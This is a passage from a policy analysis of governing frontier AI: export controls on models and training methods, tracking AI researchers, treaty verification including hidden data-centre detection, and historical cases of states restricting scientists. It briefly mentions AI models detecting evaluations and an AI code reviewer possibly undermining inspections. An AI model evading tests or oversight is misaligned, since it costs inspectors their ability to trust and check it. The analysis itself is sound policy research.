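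Commerce could reply that customers can extract a model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this weak, because the rules don't treat giving someone compiled software as a deemed export, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Commerce could also argue that some of a model's answers are controlled technology. This is plausible, since Just Security's article on model outputs describes tests in which models from four American developers all produced information that probably counts as controlled military data. But the letter named the models rather than particular kinds of answer.

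On 23 June an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order. Three days later Commerce let certain trusted partners use Mythos and exempted Anthropic's foreign employees. On 30 June it withdrew the licence requirement for both models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). As in the *Progressive* and Bernstein cases, the government backed down before a court had settled whether it had the power to impose the restrictions.

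The order still worked for 18 days. A company that depends on the government's goodwill may obey an order that a court would later strike down, and other companies may then do what the government wants without being ordered to. On 26 June another developer released its new models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. In August the administration reportedly completed a voluntary framework for advanced models but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only.

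A similar letter about a secret training method would have a firmer legal basis in one respect, because explaining a method to a foreign colleague clearly releases technology, while answering a customer's question may not. The government would still have to justify using a rule about military intelligence in a few countries to impose a worldwide requirement. The company could also escape the requirement by publishing the method, unless the government found another way to prevent publication.

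### China and Europe

China's export controls explicitly cover some algorithms. In August 2020 it added technology for recommending content to individual users, along with several speech and language technologies, to its list of restricted exports. Companies need a licence to transfer anything on the list abroad. The change came while the Trump administration was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, and it gave Beijing a say in whether the sale could include the recommendation algorithm.

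The entries mostly describe applications, so it is unclear whether they cover a general method for training language models. Chinese companies have published many such methods, including the one behind DeepSeek's R1, without visible objection from the government. But officials can apply the rules to AI companies when they want to. In January 2026 the Ministry of Commerce said it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders, complied with China's export laws.

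The European Union's export rules cover technology sent abroad electronically, but only if it relates to an item on a common list. That list has no general entry for AI training methods, and it exempts public information and basic scientific research. The EU also has no general equivalent of the deemed-export rule. A French company can therefore normally explain a method to a Chinese employee in Paris without an export licence, though it may need one if that employee later sends listed technology to China. Member states can add their own controls for public security reasons.

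Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can demand documents about general-purpose models and evaluate the models themselves, as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* explains. These powers would help officials learn what a company has built, but don't let them order the company to keep a method secret.

Britain's Export Control Act 2002 expressly protects research by allowing ministers to restrict ordinary scientific communication or the publication of information only to the extent necessary. However, the government can order inventors to keep patent applications secret.

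An American secrecy law would leave researchers in other countries free to publish the methods it covers. Even if the US government won every domestic court case, a method would stay secret only until someone abroad discovered it.

### One method, three legal questions

Suppose an American company finds a method that cuts the compute needed for training tenfold, equal to about two years of progress at a rate of 3-fold per year. One of the engineers who needs to use the method is a Chinese citizen on a work visa. The company's researchers want to present it at a conference, and the code is in an online repository.

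When a US company explains an unpublished method to a Chinese engineer who works there on a visa, US law treats this as a deemed export to China. The company probably doesn't need a licence today, because the method isn't on the control list. If the Commerce Department sent the company a letter requiring one, her colleagues would have to stop discussing the method with her until the licence arrived. The letter would have little effect if she had helped invent the method, since she would already know it. She would be breaking US law if she passed it on in Beijing without a licence, but American officials would struggle to prove this or punish her there.

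Once the company decides to publish its conference paper, it can send it to reviewers anywhere without a licence. To stop publication, the government would have to ask a judge for a prior restraint, an order blocking publication in advance, and it would have no law like the Atomic Energy Act to rely on. It could argue that rivals would gain two years and that the damage would be irreversible. A judge might well accept both points and still find the harm too indirect to justify an order. The government's chances improve if the company has applied for a patent, because a defence agency could then ask for a secrecy order before the conference.

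If the company keeps the repository private, letting the Chinese engineer read the source code is a deemed export, just like explaining the method to her, but giving her only the compiled program is not. If the company makes the repository public, the export rules no longer apply to the code. Commerce could change this by treating AI training code as it treats encryption and keeping electronic source code under control even after publication. The company would probably sue, and *Junger* suggests that a court would give some weight to what the code can do. But the rule would achieve little if publishing the paper remained legal, because a good engineer could rewrite the code from the paper.

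### Broad rules and narrow rules

A law restricting AI methods would have to define them. A broad definition, such as any information that substantially reduces the compute needed for training, would cover a lot of ordinary computer science. Several of the innovations that Barnett studied, for example, were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic. Researchers in many fields work on problems like that, and under a born-secret rule they could break the law before they knew their work had anything to do with advanced AI.

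A narrow definition avoids this problem but can reveal the secret. If a public control list named a particular way of training reasoning models, every rival would learn that it worked, which may be the most valuable part of the secret. The government can send companies confidential letters instead, but Bloomberg published the letter to Anthropic after four days. A letter also binds only the company that receives it. To restrain a second company that had found the same method, the government would have to write to it too, which would confirm that the method mattered.

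Narrow rules also go out of date. The June order named two models, and the America First Policy Institute cites reports that a successor to Mythos finished training later that month without any restriction. Developers could just as easily modify a method until it no longer matched the description in a rule.

The government could instead define covered methods by their effect, for example any unpublished technique that cuts training compute by more than a factor of three. This would exempt most small improvements, and the rule wouldn't reveal how a technique works. But some methods show their full value only in very large models, so a researcher might not know that the rule applied until after publishing. Companies would also have to report their best methods to an agency, whose records would become a valuable target for foreign spies.

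Speed is another difficulty. Mark and Scher estimate that the White House can take up to 90 days to review a major proposed rule and 90 more to review the final version, with 30 to 60 days of public comment in between. These steps alone could take seven or eight months, and a method may not stay secret that long. Congress could exempt AI rules from them, and existing law allows some exceptions for military matters and emergencies.

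Faster and more secret rules would be harder to defend in court, because judges expect a licensing scheme that affects speech to have clear standards. Congress could let judges examine secret criteria in closed hearings, as they already do with some surveillance requests. Researchers who couldn't see the criteria would still have to guess which papers were illegal to publish, and cautious ones would probably withhold work that officials never meant to restrict.

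## Which experts matter, and how could their work be checked?

Besides secrecy rules, the other substitute for chip controls is to track the people able to improve AI and check what they are working on. Secrecy rules limit what researchers may share, but a researcher can still make the next advance for her own government, and the rules give a rival state no way to check whether she is trying to. Barnett and Scher call human expertise a critical and neglected point of control, though they warn that AI systems may have made the experts obsolete by the time governments need this form of control.

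Most of the detailed work on this comes from MIRI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the draft treaty that would leave clusters of up to sixteen H100-equivalents unregistered. Two of the treaty's articles deal with research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how states could check that others were obeying those articles. Both assume that governments have agreed to halt frontier AI, so they are less useful to a government that only wants to stay ahead.

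### How many people matter?

Scher and colleagues give several counts, from a small core to everyone with some relevant skill.

| Group | Estimate | How they made it |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Probably hundreds | Mainly one laboratory head's remark in an interview |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | About 5,000 | Contributor lists for six models, which add up to 2,708, plus an allowance for other companies |
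| People who attend top AI conferences | About 70,000 | No method given |
| Employees of the main chip and hardware companies | About 1 million | Staff totals for ten companies, which add up to 896,000 |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions | Users of a site for sharing AI models (8 million), students of a popular online course (4.8 million) and professional software developers (47 million) |

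The figure of 5,000 is a rough estimate. The lists include 470 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5, 1,135 to Google's Gemini 1.5, 559 to Meta's Llama 3, and fewer than 200 to each of three Chinese models. Anthropic and xAI publish too little to count, so Scher and colleagues nearly doubled the total to allow for them and others. Each company also decides who counts as a contributor, and the lists cover models from 2024 and 2025.

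The figure of hundreds has even less evidence behind it. David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge compute budget to develop a frontier model. This is one person's view of who can run an enormous project without wasting money, and those people may not be the ones who would find a new method. The million hardware employees include everyone at Samsung and Huawei, which also make phones. Scher and colleagues think that group may include only a few thousand crucial researchers.

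In his later paper, Scher calls tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate. But the right number depends on what a government is worried about. A secret project to train a frontier model would probably want people who have already managed very large training runs, and most of them are among the 5,000. A project to find a completely different way of building AI could recruit from almost anywhere. Only eight people wrote the paper that introduced the Transformer, and the next group like that may not work for a leading company.

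### How closely could governments track them?

Tracking can range from an occasional phone call to a guarded office. The table lists five levels. A government could use several at once and reserve the more intrusive ones for a few people.

| Degree of tracking | What officials could learn | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary contact | Who works in the field, and what they choose to share | Anyone who avoids officials |
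| Employment records | Who has changed jobs or dropped out of sight | What people do at work, and any second job |
| Travel reports | Possible recruitment or collaboration abroad | Work done remotely |
| Interviews | Direct answers, and contradictions between colleagues | Lies that colleagues have agreed on |
| Monitored workplaces | Code, documents and experiments | Work on other machines in other places |

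Employment records could help officials find hidden AI projects. If a dozen specialists in large-scale training left different companies within a few months and all joined an obscure logistics firm, an official would have good reason to visit the firm, even without knowing what any of them was doing. The method has a precedent in the programmes that kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work, but few people have proposed it for AI. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals for international AI agreements. Five include protection for whistleblowers, four include interviews or human intelligence, and only two, both co-written by Scher, include monitoring of researchers' employment.

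China already controls the travel of some AI researchers. DeepSeek staff began handing in their passports soon after the company released R1, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that people doing important AI work at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official approval to go abroad. Rules in force since 1 July 2026 also restrict companies from sending technical staff abroad, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. It argues that Australia and its partners should use better funding to keep researchers instead of copying China's coercion.

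These controls may help China protect its methods and retain its experts, but they give other countries no assurance about what those experts are doing, and could make verification harder. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that international inspectors interview researchers in neutral locations, with guarantees of privacy and safety. A researcher without a passport can't travel to such an interview, and can't easily seek asylum after reporting a secret project.

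### What would the draft agreement restrict?

The agreement aims to prevent superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Article VIII restricts research that would bring superintelligence much closer or make cheating harder to detect. It covers training methods that would greatly improve general-purpose AI or sharply reduce the compute it needs, and methods for training outside monitored facilities. It also covers better AI chip designs and manufacturing methods, partly because a data centre with more efficient chips uses less electricity and is easier to hide.

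Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal if it did not advance general abilities. An international technical body would divide restricted research into controlled work, which states must monitor, and prohibited work, which they must prevent. States could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish prohibited work. Scher and colleagues made this list long to cover work that crosses borders. If a company in one country employed someone in a second country to operate chips in a third, all three states would be responsible for stopping it.

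The United States and China would have most of the power to decide which research is restricted. They would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could later add others. The council would appoint the head of the technical body, and only the council could remove them. Each council member could also veto the body's decisions. In an emergency, the head could immediately change which research is restricted, including in other states, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Other states would each send a representative to the division that handles research, but would have no veto.

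Under Article IX, each state would enforce this through an agency that kept in touch with researchers whose work was close to the boundary, punished violations and gave people a secure way to report accidental discoveries. For example, someone trying to make a medical model cheaper to train may find a trick that works for every model.

The United States and China could check each other's compliance by interviewing researchers who had done restricted work or were now doing similar work, although the researchers' home state could supervise the interviews. The technical body could also monitor these researchers' employment, and the two governments could place auditors in high-risk organisations.

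The rules on training would provide another check. Anyone training a model with more than 10²² operations could use only methods on an approved list, and American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run. An unlisted method in the code would suggest that somebody had done prohibited research.

### Twenty-eight ways to check

Scher lists 28 mechanisms for checking compliance with such restrictions. Eight are for finding or preventing covert projects, twelve are for organisations that have declared themselves to inspectors, five are for checking what declared chips are doing, and three are for keeping dangerous models, methods and data from spreading. Five of the 28 are not verification in the usual sense. One of these is for national leaders to announce that joining a covert project is a serious offence even if a superior orders it.

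He has three kinds of violator in mind: a secret state project, a well-known company that mostly obeys the law, and academics or small groups who carry on out of conviction. The table lists the mechanisms he considers most valuable and two others that would be quick to introduce.

| Mechanism | Main use | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower channels | Finding covert projects | Ready | Someone has to be willing to speak |
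| Intelligence gathering | Finding covert projects | Ready | AI research leaves few physical traces |
| Interviews | Finding covert projects | Ready | People can lie |
| Signed statements by several employees | Checking declared organisations | Ready | A skilled violator would simply sign |
| Automated code review | Checking declared organisations | Existing tools need adapting | Inspectors can't easily confirm that they have all the code |
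| Monitoring what people ask AI models to do | Catching research done with AI | Needs development | Covers only monitored chips |
| Reviewing training runs for new methods | Stopping covert groups from using large clusters | Needs development | Misses training in secret data centres |

For declared organisations, Scher prefers automated checks. In a code review, an AI system would read a company's code, experiment logs and research documents. It would report only what inspectors need to know, for instance that a program contains a new training algorithm, so they would not have to see the company's other secrets. The review works only if the AI system is competent, hard to fool and not trying to undermine the inspection. Inspectors could also station people in the building, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done at every US nuclear power plant since 1978.

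Reviewing training runs would help inspectors find small covert projects. Many methods that do well in small experiments fail in large models, so a group that had invented a new method would want to test it on a large cluster. Inspectors would be watching nearly all large clusters, and the review would catch the group when it tried to use one of them.

Some of the other mechanisms are weak on their own. Inspectors could test new AI models for improvements that nobody can explain, but researchers can't reliably predict how capable a model should be, and models are getting better at detecting when they are being tested. Lie detectors are another option, and the CIA and the National Security Agency require them for their staff, but scientists have not established that they work as a screening tool. Scher thinks that even an unreliable result could help investigators decide where to look next.

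Scher guesses that once governments made this research a crime, total effort on it would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because most researchers and investors would not risk prison or bankruptcy. He calls the estimate speculative, and it depends on people believing that the authorities would catch them. If it were right, the equivalent of 50 to 500 of the 5,000 people at the top companies would still be working on prohibited research.

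### Why secret data centres are the hardest problem

Scher considers the most difficult challenge to be data centres that inspectors don't know about. A covert group could use one to test ideas and to run existing AI models that suggest ideas and write code. If those models became good enough to do most of the research, the group would need chips but hardly any experts, so tracking people would reveal very little.

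Research doesn't always need many chips. About half of the innovations that Barnett studied could have been developed on a cluster of eight H100s, and Scher knows of no technique that would reliably find every cluster of that size.

Koopmanschap and Barten are fairly pessimistic about finding even larger sites. They think inspectors could find most facilities of about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tried to hide them, mainly because satellites can see the cooling equipment. A facility with 1,000 has the sort of cooling that a hospital or hotel might have, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container. In a test they cite, software searching satellite images found every data centre that used more than 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. They could not rule out that sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents would go undetected if their owners actively concealed them.

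Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, is more optimistic, at least about a country whose electricity companies cooperate. Sixteen H100s and their cooling use about 26 kilowatts day and night, roughly as much as twenty American homes. Very few businesses have such steady demand, so a cluster with its own electricity meter would stand out. The owner could instead hide it in a business that uses at least five times as much power. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites are large enough to hide sixteen chips.

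If inspectors choose sites at random, their chance of finding at least one of *k* hidden clusters among *N* possible sites after *n* visits is roughly

1 − (1 − n/N)ᵏ.

A covert training run of 10²⁶ operations, finished within two years, would need about 130 clusters of sixteen chips. Inspectors making just under 3,000 visits a year would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. They would need about 6,700 visits a year if they also had to allow for small clusters in much larger businesses. By comparison, the US workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year. Parshall's estimates assume that inspectors never overlook a cluster on a site they visit, and they leave out violators who generate their own electricity.

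The method works against large training runs because they need many hiding places, but it is much less effective against research. A group testing ideas may need just one cluster. To have a 95% chance of finding it, inspectors would have to visit 95% of the 235,000 sites, or about 112,000 a year for two years. Inspectors could therefore use the power grid to help enforce a ban on large training runs, but they would probably find a small research project only if someone who knew about it told them.

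### How likely is it that someone would talk?

A covert project is hard to hide for the same reason that a company's secrets are hard to keep. If we again invent a 1% chance per year that each member independently exposes the project, a project of 200 people again has an 87% chance of exposure within a year, and one of 20 people has an 18% chance. Over five years the smaller project's risk rises to 63%, so even a small group would struggle to stay hidden for as long as a halt might need to last.

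These results depend heavily on the 1% figure. If a government picked only loyal staff and reduced each person's chance of talking to 0.1%, a project of 200 people would be as likely to stay secret as an unscreened project of 20. The members' choices also aren't independent, because they work under the same threats and hear the same justification. Perhaps nobody will talk, or several will after one event that shocks them all.

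Splitting a project between sites increases the number of people who could reveal it. Parshall estimates that each sixteen-chip cluster needs a technician about once a year. The 130 clusters would therefore keep one or two technicians busy full time, and electricians, internet providers and staff at the host businesses might also notice something unusual. Most of these people would not be AI experts, so a system that tracked only researchers would miss some of the most likely witnesses.

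*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that at least 87% of the whistleblowers it examined had some moral motive and at least 90% worked for the organisation they reported. Only 13% sought anonymity, and between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation. All of these people came forward, so the cases can't show how many others knew something and kept quiet. They suggest that a whistleblowing scheme should appeal to conscience as well as offer money, and that protection from retaliation matters at least as much as a confidential phone line.

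The draft agreement would require states to give whistleblowers and their families asylum or similar protection, and would bar secrecy clauses in employment contracts from preventing them from reporting violations. Scher and colleagues are less sure about paying whistleblowers, because a government might see this as bribing its citizens to betray their country. Writing separately, Scher is more supportive of payment and cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010.

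Scher and Thiergart rate whistleblower programmes as highly feasible within a year. That is plausible for setting one up, but it would be harder to persuade an engineer at a guarded military site to use it when her parents live in the same country.

### Searching for a hundred violators

Instead of waiting for someone to come forward, governments could screen researchers for signs of prohibited work. Suppose 100 people are breaking the rules, and officials have a test, perhaps an interview combined with a check of work records. It catches 90% of violators and wrongly flags 5% of innocent people. If the officials test *N* people, the share of those flagged who are guilty is

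(0.9 × 100) / (0.9 × 100 + 0.05 × (N − 100)).

The table compares searching the staff of top companies with searching everyone who attends the main conferences. The last column assumes that officials then give everyone flagged a second test that is equally accurate and independent of the first.

| People tested | Violators flagged | Innocent people flagged | Guilty share after one test | Guilty share after two |
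|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 90 | 245 | 27% | 87% |
| 70,000 | 90 | 3,495 | 2.5% | 32% |

In the larger group, officials would have to investigate almost 3,500 innocent people to catch the same 90 violators. For half of those flagged to be guilty, the test could wrongly flag only about 0.13% of innocent people, and we have no reason to think any interview or lie detector is that accurate. A second test would help a lot, but 19 of the 100 violators would escape instead of 10. It would also help less than the table suggests, because someone who seems nervous in one interview will probably seem nervous in the next.

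A narrow search is more accurate only if the violators are in the group that officials search. If half of the hundred violators never worked for a top company, screening only the 5,000 would miss those fifty.

Violators are easier to detect if they all work on the same project, because finding one may be enough to expose the rest. Officials could then use a much more cautious test. Suppose it catches only 10% of violators but wrongly flags just one innocent person in a thousand. Among 70,000 people, including 100 violators, it would flag about ten violators and seventy innocent people, and it would almost certainly find at least one member of the project. The same test would be much less useful against 100 violators working alone, since about ninety would go undetected and could carry on.

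### Objections and replies

A government could use any system that tracks researchers to watch people it dislikes. Scher accepts that officials could use some of his mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous, because a company that built a superintelligence it could control might give one to ten people unrivalled power. They propose narrow legal powers, international oversight and transparency as safeguards.

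The comparison will persuade only people who think superintelligence is likely fairly soon. The safeguards also depend heavily on the United States and China, and China already restricts its researchers' travel. Whistleblower channels offer a better answer, because Scher rates them among the most useful mechanisms and they are also among the least intrusive. A government could start with those and with voluntary contact, and monitor individuals only once it had evidence against them.

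The boundary of restricted research is another weak point, because the same technique can improve both a medical model and a general one. The draft agreement addresses this by letting researchers ask for a ruling. Scher also suggests that high-risk organisations register their plans in advance. Inspectors would then be at fault if they approved a plan that turned out to involve prohibited work, and hiding a plan would itself be evidence against a company.

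But he admits it is hard to predict what a piece of research will lead to, and he leaves open which research a treaty should prohibit. Until somebody settles this, nobody can say how often an inspector would wrongly flag innocent work, so the 5% in the example could be far too low.

States may also refuse to let inspectors in. Under the draft agreement, a country would have 24 hours to open a suspected site. During that time, officials could watch the site and search people leaving it. But each country would face at most twenty such inspections a year, and the Executive Council would have to approve each one by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter because it gives states no right to refuse a challenge inspection, but no state has ever requested one.

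Scher and colleagues expect the two governments to rely largely on their own intelligence agencies and to promise not to interfere with each other's satellites and other remote monitoring. A veto would also give the other side some evidence of a violation, but not proof, since a government might refuse simply to protect an ordinary military secret. The more hopeful results about electricity don't remove this difficulty, because Parshall assumes that inspectors can trust the data from the grid, which a state hiding a project could falsify.

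Small groups with new methods are the hardest case. Scher and colleagues concede that a different approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers, and that the agreement they propose would fail if it succeeded. They hope that legal penalties and social disapproval would discourage most people from trying. Scher expects small groups to make slow progress, if any, unless they discover a completely new way to build AI.

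That seems right for groups improving today's methods, because they would eventually need a large cluster. It is much less reassuring for a group that didn't need one. If each person had a 1% yearly risk of exposure, a group of five would have only about a 5% chance of being exposed in a year. Inspectors would be most likely to notice them if they published their results, as people who act from conviction sometimes do, or if they tried to recruit someone who refused and reported them.

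## What happened when states restricted, watched or recruited scientists?

No government has yet monitored AI researchers on the scale the draft agreement would require. But for eighty years, governments have recruited, paid, investigated and detained scientists whose knowledge they thought too valuable or dangerous to let go. The older cases are easier to judge because we know how they ended.

### Operation Paperclip

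In 1945 the United States wanted to recruit Germany's weapons engineers and keep them from the Soviet Union. Under a secret programme known as Operation Paperclip, it brought in more than 1,600 German scientists, engineers and technicians by 1959. They came on contracts, their families followed, and many became citizens. President Truman had barred committed Nazis from the programme, but officials played down Nazi ties in the files of people they wanted. The best-known recruit, Wernher von Braun, had been an SS officer, and concentration-camp prisoners had built his V-2 rockets in conditions that killed thousands of them.

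The programme succeeded as a recruitment effort. Von Braun's team developed the army's Redstone missile, launched the first American satellite in January 1958 and led the design of the Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon.

It did much less to deny German expertise to the Soviet Union. In October 1946 Soviet soldiers put more than 2,000 other German specialists, most of whom had no choice, on trains to the Soviet Union. Soviet managers questioned the rocket engineers, gave them design studies, kept them away from the most advanced work and sent nearly all of them home during the 1950s. Soviet engineers then launched the first satellite in October 1957, almost four months before the Americans, who had the better-known Germans. The Soviet Union was first partly because it had good engineers of its own, who needed foreign help for only a few years.

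### Paying Soviet weapons scientists

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, its weapons laboratories ran out of money. A US National Academies committee that studied Russian institutes in the mid-1990s repeatedly heard that a mid-level researcher earned about $100 a month. Western governments feared that people who could make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons would sell their skills to countries such as Iran or North Korea. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia therefore set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which began paying these scientists in 1994 to do civilian research.

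When Russia was pulling out of the programme, The Moscow Times (2011) reported that foreign spending on it had totalled $1 billion and that it had reached tens of thousands of experts. That averages about $60 million a year, which is very little for weapons policy.

In 2001 GAO reported that about 6,500 senior weapons scientists had worked on US-funded projects the year before, roughly 9% to 22% of the estimated 30,000 to 75,000 in the former Soviet Union. The State Department didn't know exactly how many senior scientists there were or where they all worked, and it had no access to those at critical biological institutes under the Russian defence ministry. It also didn't directly monitor what the scientists it paid were doing.

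Early evaluations were favourable. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996) concluded that the centre had improved international security. Newspapers had suggested that the centre's grants were subsidising Russian military research, because many recipients worked on civilian projects only part-time. The council found no evidence of this, but the centre's officials said they had never aimed to stop all weapons work. Alessi and Lehman's *Science in the Pursuit of Peace* (1998) credited the centre with keeping thousands of weapons scientists at home, though Lehman was not a neutral judge, having chaired its governing board for many years.

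None of this shows how many scientists would have left without the money. The best published evidence I know of is indirect. *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005) surveyed 602 Russian scientists with relevant skills.

About a fifth of the scientists said they would consider working in North Korea, Syria, Iran or Iraq, and those who had received Western grants were less willing. Scientists who applied for grants may already have preferred the West, so the grants may explain only part of the difference.

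Russia also used restriction. In late 1992 its police stopped several dozen missile specialists and relatives at a Moscow airport as they tried to leave for North Korea. Neither approach stopped everyone. The International Atomic Energy Agency reported in 2011 that a foreign specialist who had worked for many years in his own country's nuclear weapons programme had been in Iran from about 1996 to 2002. Press reports identified him as a former Soviet scientist, and he denied having helped with weapons. The centre was probably a good-value way to reduce the risk of a mass departure, but it couldn't guarantee that every scientist would stay.

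Paying AI researchers to do something else would cost far more. Meta reportedly hired the head of one of Apple's AI teams in 2025 with a package worth more than $200 million over several years, about a fifth of what the Moscow programme spent in its first 17 years. Soviet scientists were also cheap to redirect because their old employer could no longer pay them. A fund for AI researchers would have to compete with some of the richest companies in the world, unless a ban had already eliminated the researchers' jobs.

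### Qian Xuesen

Qian Xuesen came to the United States from China as a student in 1935 and became one of the country's leading rocket scientists. He helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, and in 1945 the US government sent him to Germany, where he questioned von Braun. In 1950 officials withdrew his security clearance, accusing him of having belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, which he denied. He then decided to return to China.

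The government ordered his deportation but also kept him from leaving for five years, hoping that what he knew would go out of date. He finally left in September 1955, after talks in which China freed captured American airmen. The next year China put him in charge of its new missile academy. The country launched its first ballistic missile in 1960, tested one with a live nuclear warhead in 1966 and put a satellite into orbit in 1970.

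China would surely have built missiles without Qian, though probably later. Its first missile was a copy of a Soviet one, Soviet advisers helped until 1960, and many other scientists had also returned from abroad.

Still, the five-year delay did not achieve its purpose. Some of his technical knowledge had aged by 1955, but China mainly needed someone who could choose the right problems, organise a large programme and train hundreds of engineers, and those abilities stay useful much longer than a secret does. A year of paid leave for a departing AI researcher has the same limitation. A particular training method may be outdated by the end of the year, but the researcher will still be good at finding the next one.

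### The China Initiative

The US Justice Department started the China Initiative in November 2018 to stop Chinese economic espionage, and dropped the name in February 2022. The initiative covered hacking and corporate theft, but also professors who failed to declare links with Chinese institutions when applying for federal grants. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin et al., 2022) reports that the government openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and brought criminal charges against two dozen.

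Many of the academic cases failed. Police arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in January 2021. His laboratory closed and his research group dispersed, and a year later prosecutors dropped all the charges. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee. Guo, Aloe and Hao (2021) of *MIT Technology Review* compiled a database of the initiative's 77 known cases, which had more than 150 defendants. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter had been convicted by then.

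The initiative did catch some spies. In November 2021 a jury convicted Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer, of trying to steal aircraft-engine technology. But that case and the later prosecution of Linwei Ding, who worked at Google, each began with evidence about a particular person and a particular theft, so prosecutors didn't need to search university paperwork to find either man.

To measure the effect on everyone else, Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at US universities between December 2021 and March 2022.

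| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Do not feel safe as an academic researcher | 72% |
| Worry about collaborating with China | 65% |
| Have thought about leaving the United States | 61% |
| Want to avoid applying for federal grants (among those who have held one) | 45% |
| Fear conducting research | 42% |
| Want to contribute to US leadership in science | 89% |

These figures probably overstate the problem. The sample wasn't random, and scientists who were upset about the initiative had more reason to respond. The survey also came soon after a rise in hostility towards Asian Americans during the pandemic, and 83% of respondents had been insulted outside work in the previous year. Leaving is much harder than thinking about it, so fewer scientists probably left than considered it.

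The evidence that scientists actually moved is more modest. Xie and colleagues used the addresses on 2.3 million scientific papers to track scientists of Chinese origin who returned from the United States to China. Returns had been growing for years. They were already three to five times their 2005–2010 level by 2018, and five to six times that level in most fields by 2021. The initiative may have accelerated the trend, but China was also spending more on science and offering better jobs. The number returning was still very small compared with the number who stayed.

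Even a few departures can matter, though, if they include leading scientists. Song-Chun Zhu, a prominent computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, announced in 2019 that he would return to China, and now heads Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist with no Chinese ancestry, was one of the most famous scientists convicted under the initiative, for lying about his Chinese funding. In 2025 he took a post at Tsinghua University's campus in Shenzhen.

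### China's limits on travel

For years, China has restricted travel by nuclear scientists, some university researchers and executives of state companies. The approval rule for staff at firms such as DeepSeek extends these restrictions to private companies. Before the rule, some engineers only had to report foreign trips. ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026), a Bloomberg report from May, says officials choose people by how important they are to the country, not just by rank or employer.

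In September the restrictions expanded to include the spouses and children of some AI and semiconductor executives, who now need approval even for short trips, according to *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), which summarises another Bloomberg report. This isn't a complete ban on travel, and it is unclear how many families it affects. Everything known about these approvals comes from anonymous sources.

A published regulation that took effect on 15 September also lets officials bar a citizen from leaving the country for violating export controls or similar rules in ways that "may endanger" industrial or technological security, in Sinocism's translation. Song and Guan (2026), writing for a Chinese law firm, stress that this requires a violation, and that a person's occupation or employer isn't enough. If they are right, the reported approval system for AI staff goes further than the regulation. The regulation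 sets no maximum length for this kind of ban. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist quoted in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), also warns that officials can define the offences vaguely.

Manus is the clearest case so far of China using such powers against AI founders. The company started in Beijing, moved to Singapore in July 2025 and agreed that December to sell itself to Meta for about $2 billion. In March 2026 officials summoned two of its founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing and told them they couldn't leave China, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). A month later the government ordered Manus and Meta to undo the deal. By September Manus was independent again under its original founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal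 collapses* (2026).

The Chinese government succeeded in blocking Meta's deal with Manus, but Gordon (2026), in *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*, suggests that some other founders may now set up abroad from the start. Bloomberg similarly suggests that engineers may leave early in their careers, before anyone considers them important.

An exit ban would defeat its purpose if it drove away more future top researchers as students than it later kept from leaving. Suppose 5% of China's future top researchers would have left after becoming well known, and a ban keeps all of them. If the prospect of the ban persuades more than 5% to leave while they are still students, China ends up with fewer top researchers than it would have had without the ban. Nobody yet has data on how many students are leaving for this reason, since the restrictions on private firms are less than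 a year old.

### Where AI researchers train and work

More elite AI researchers now work in China than in the United States, according to a Carnegie China study described in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026). That is a large change from 2022, when, by MacroPolo's count, 42% of top-tier researchers worked in the United States and 28% in China. But such counts usually rely on papers at leading conferences, and the leading American companies publish much less than they used to, so the counts may miss many of those companies' best researchers.

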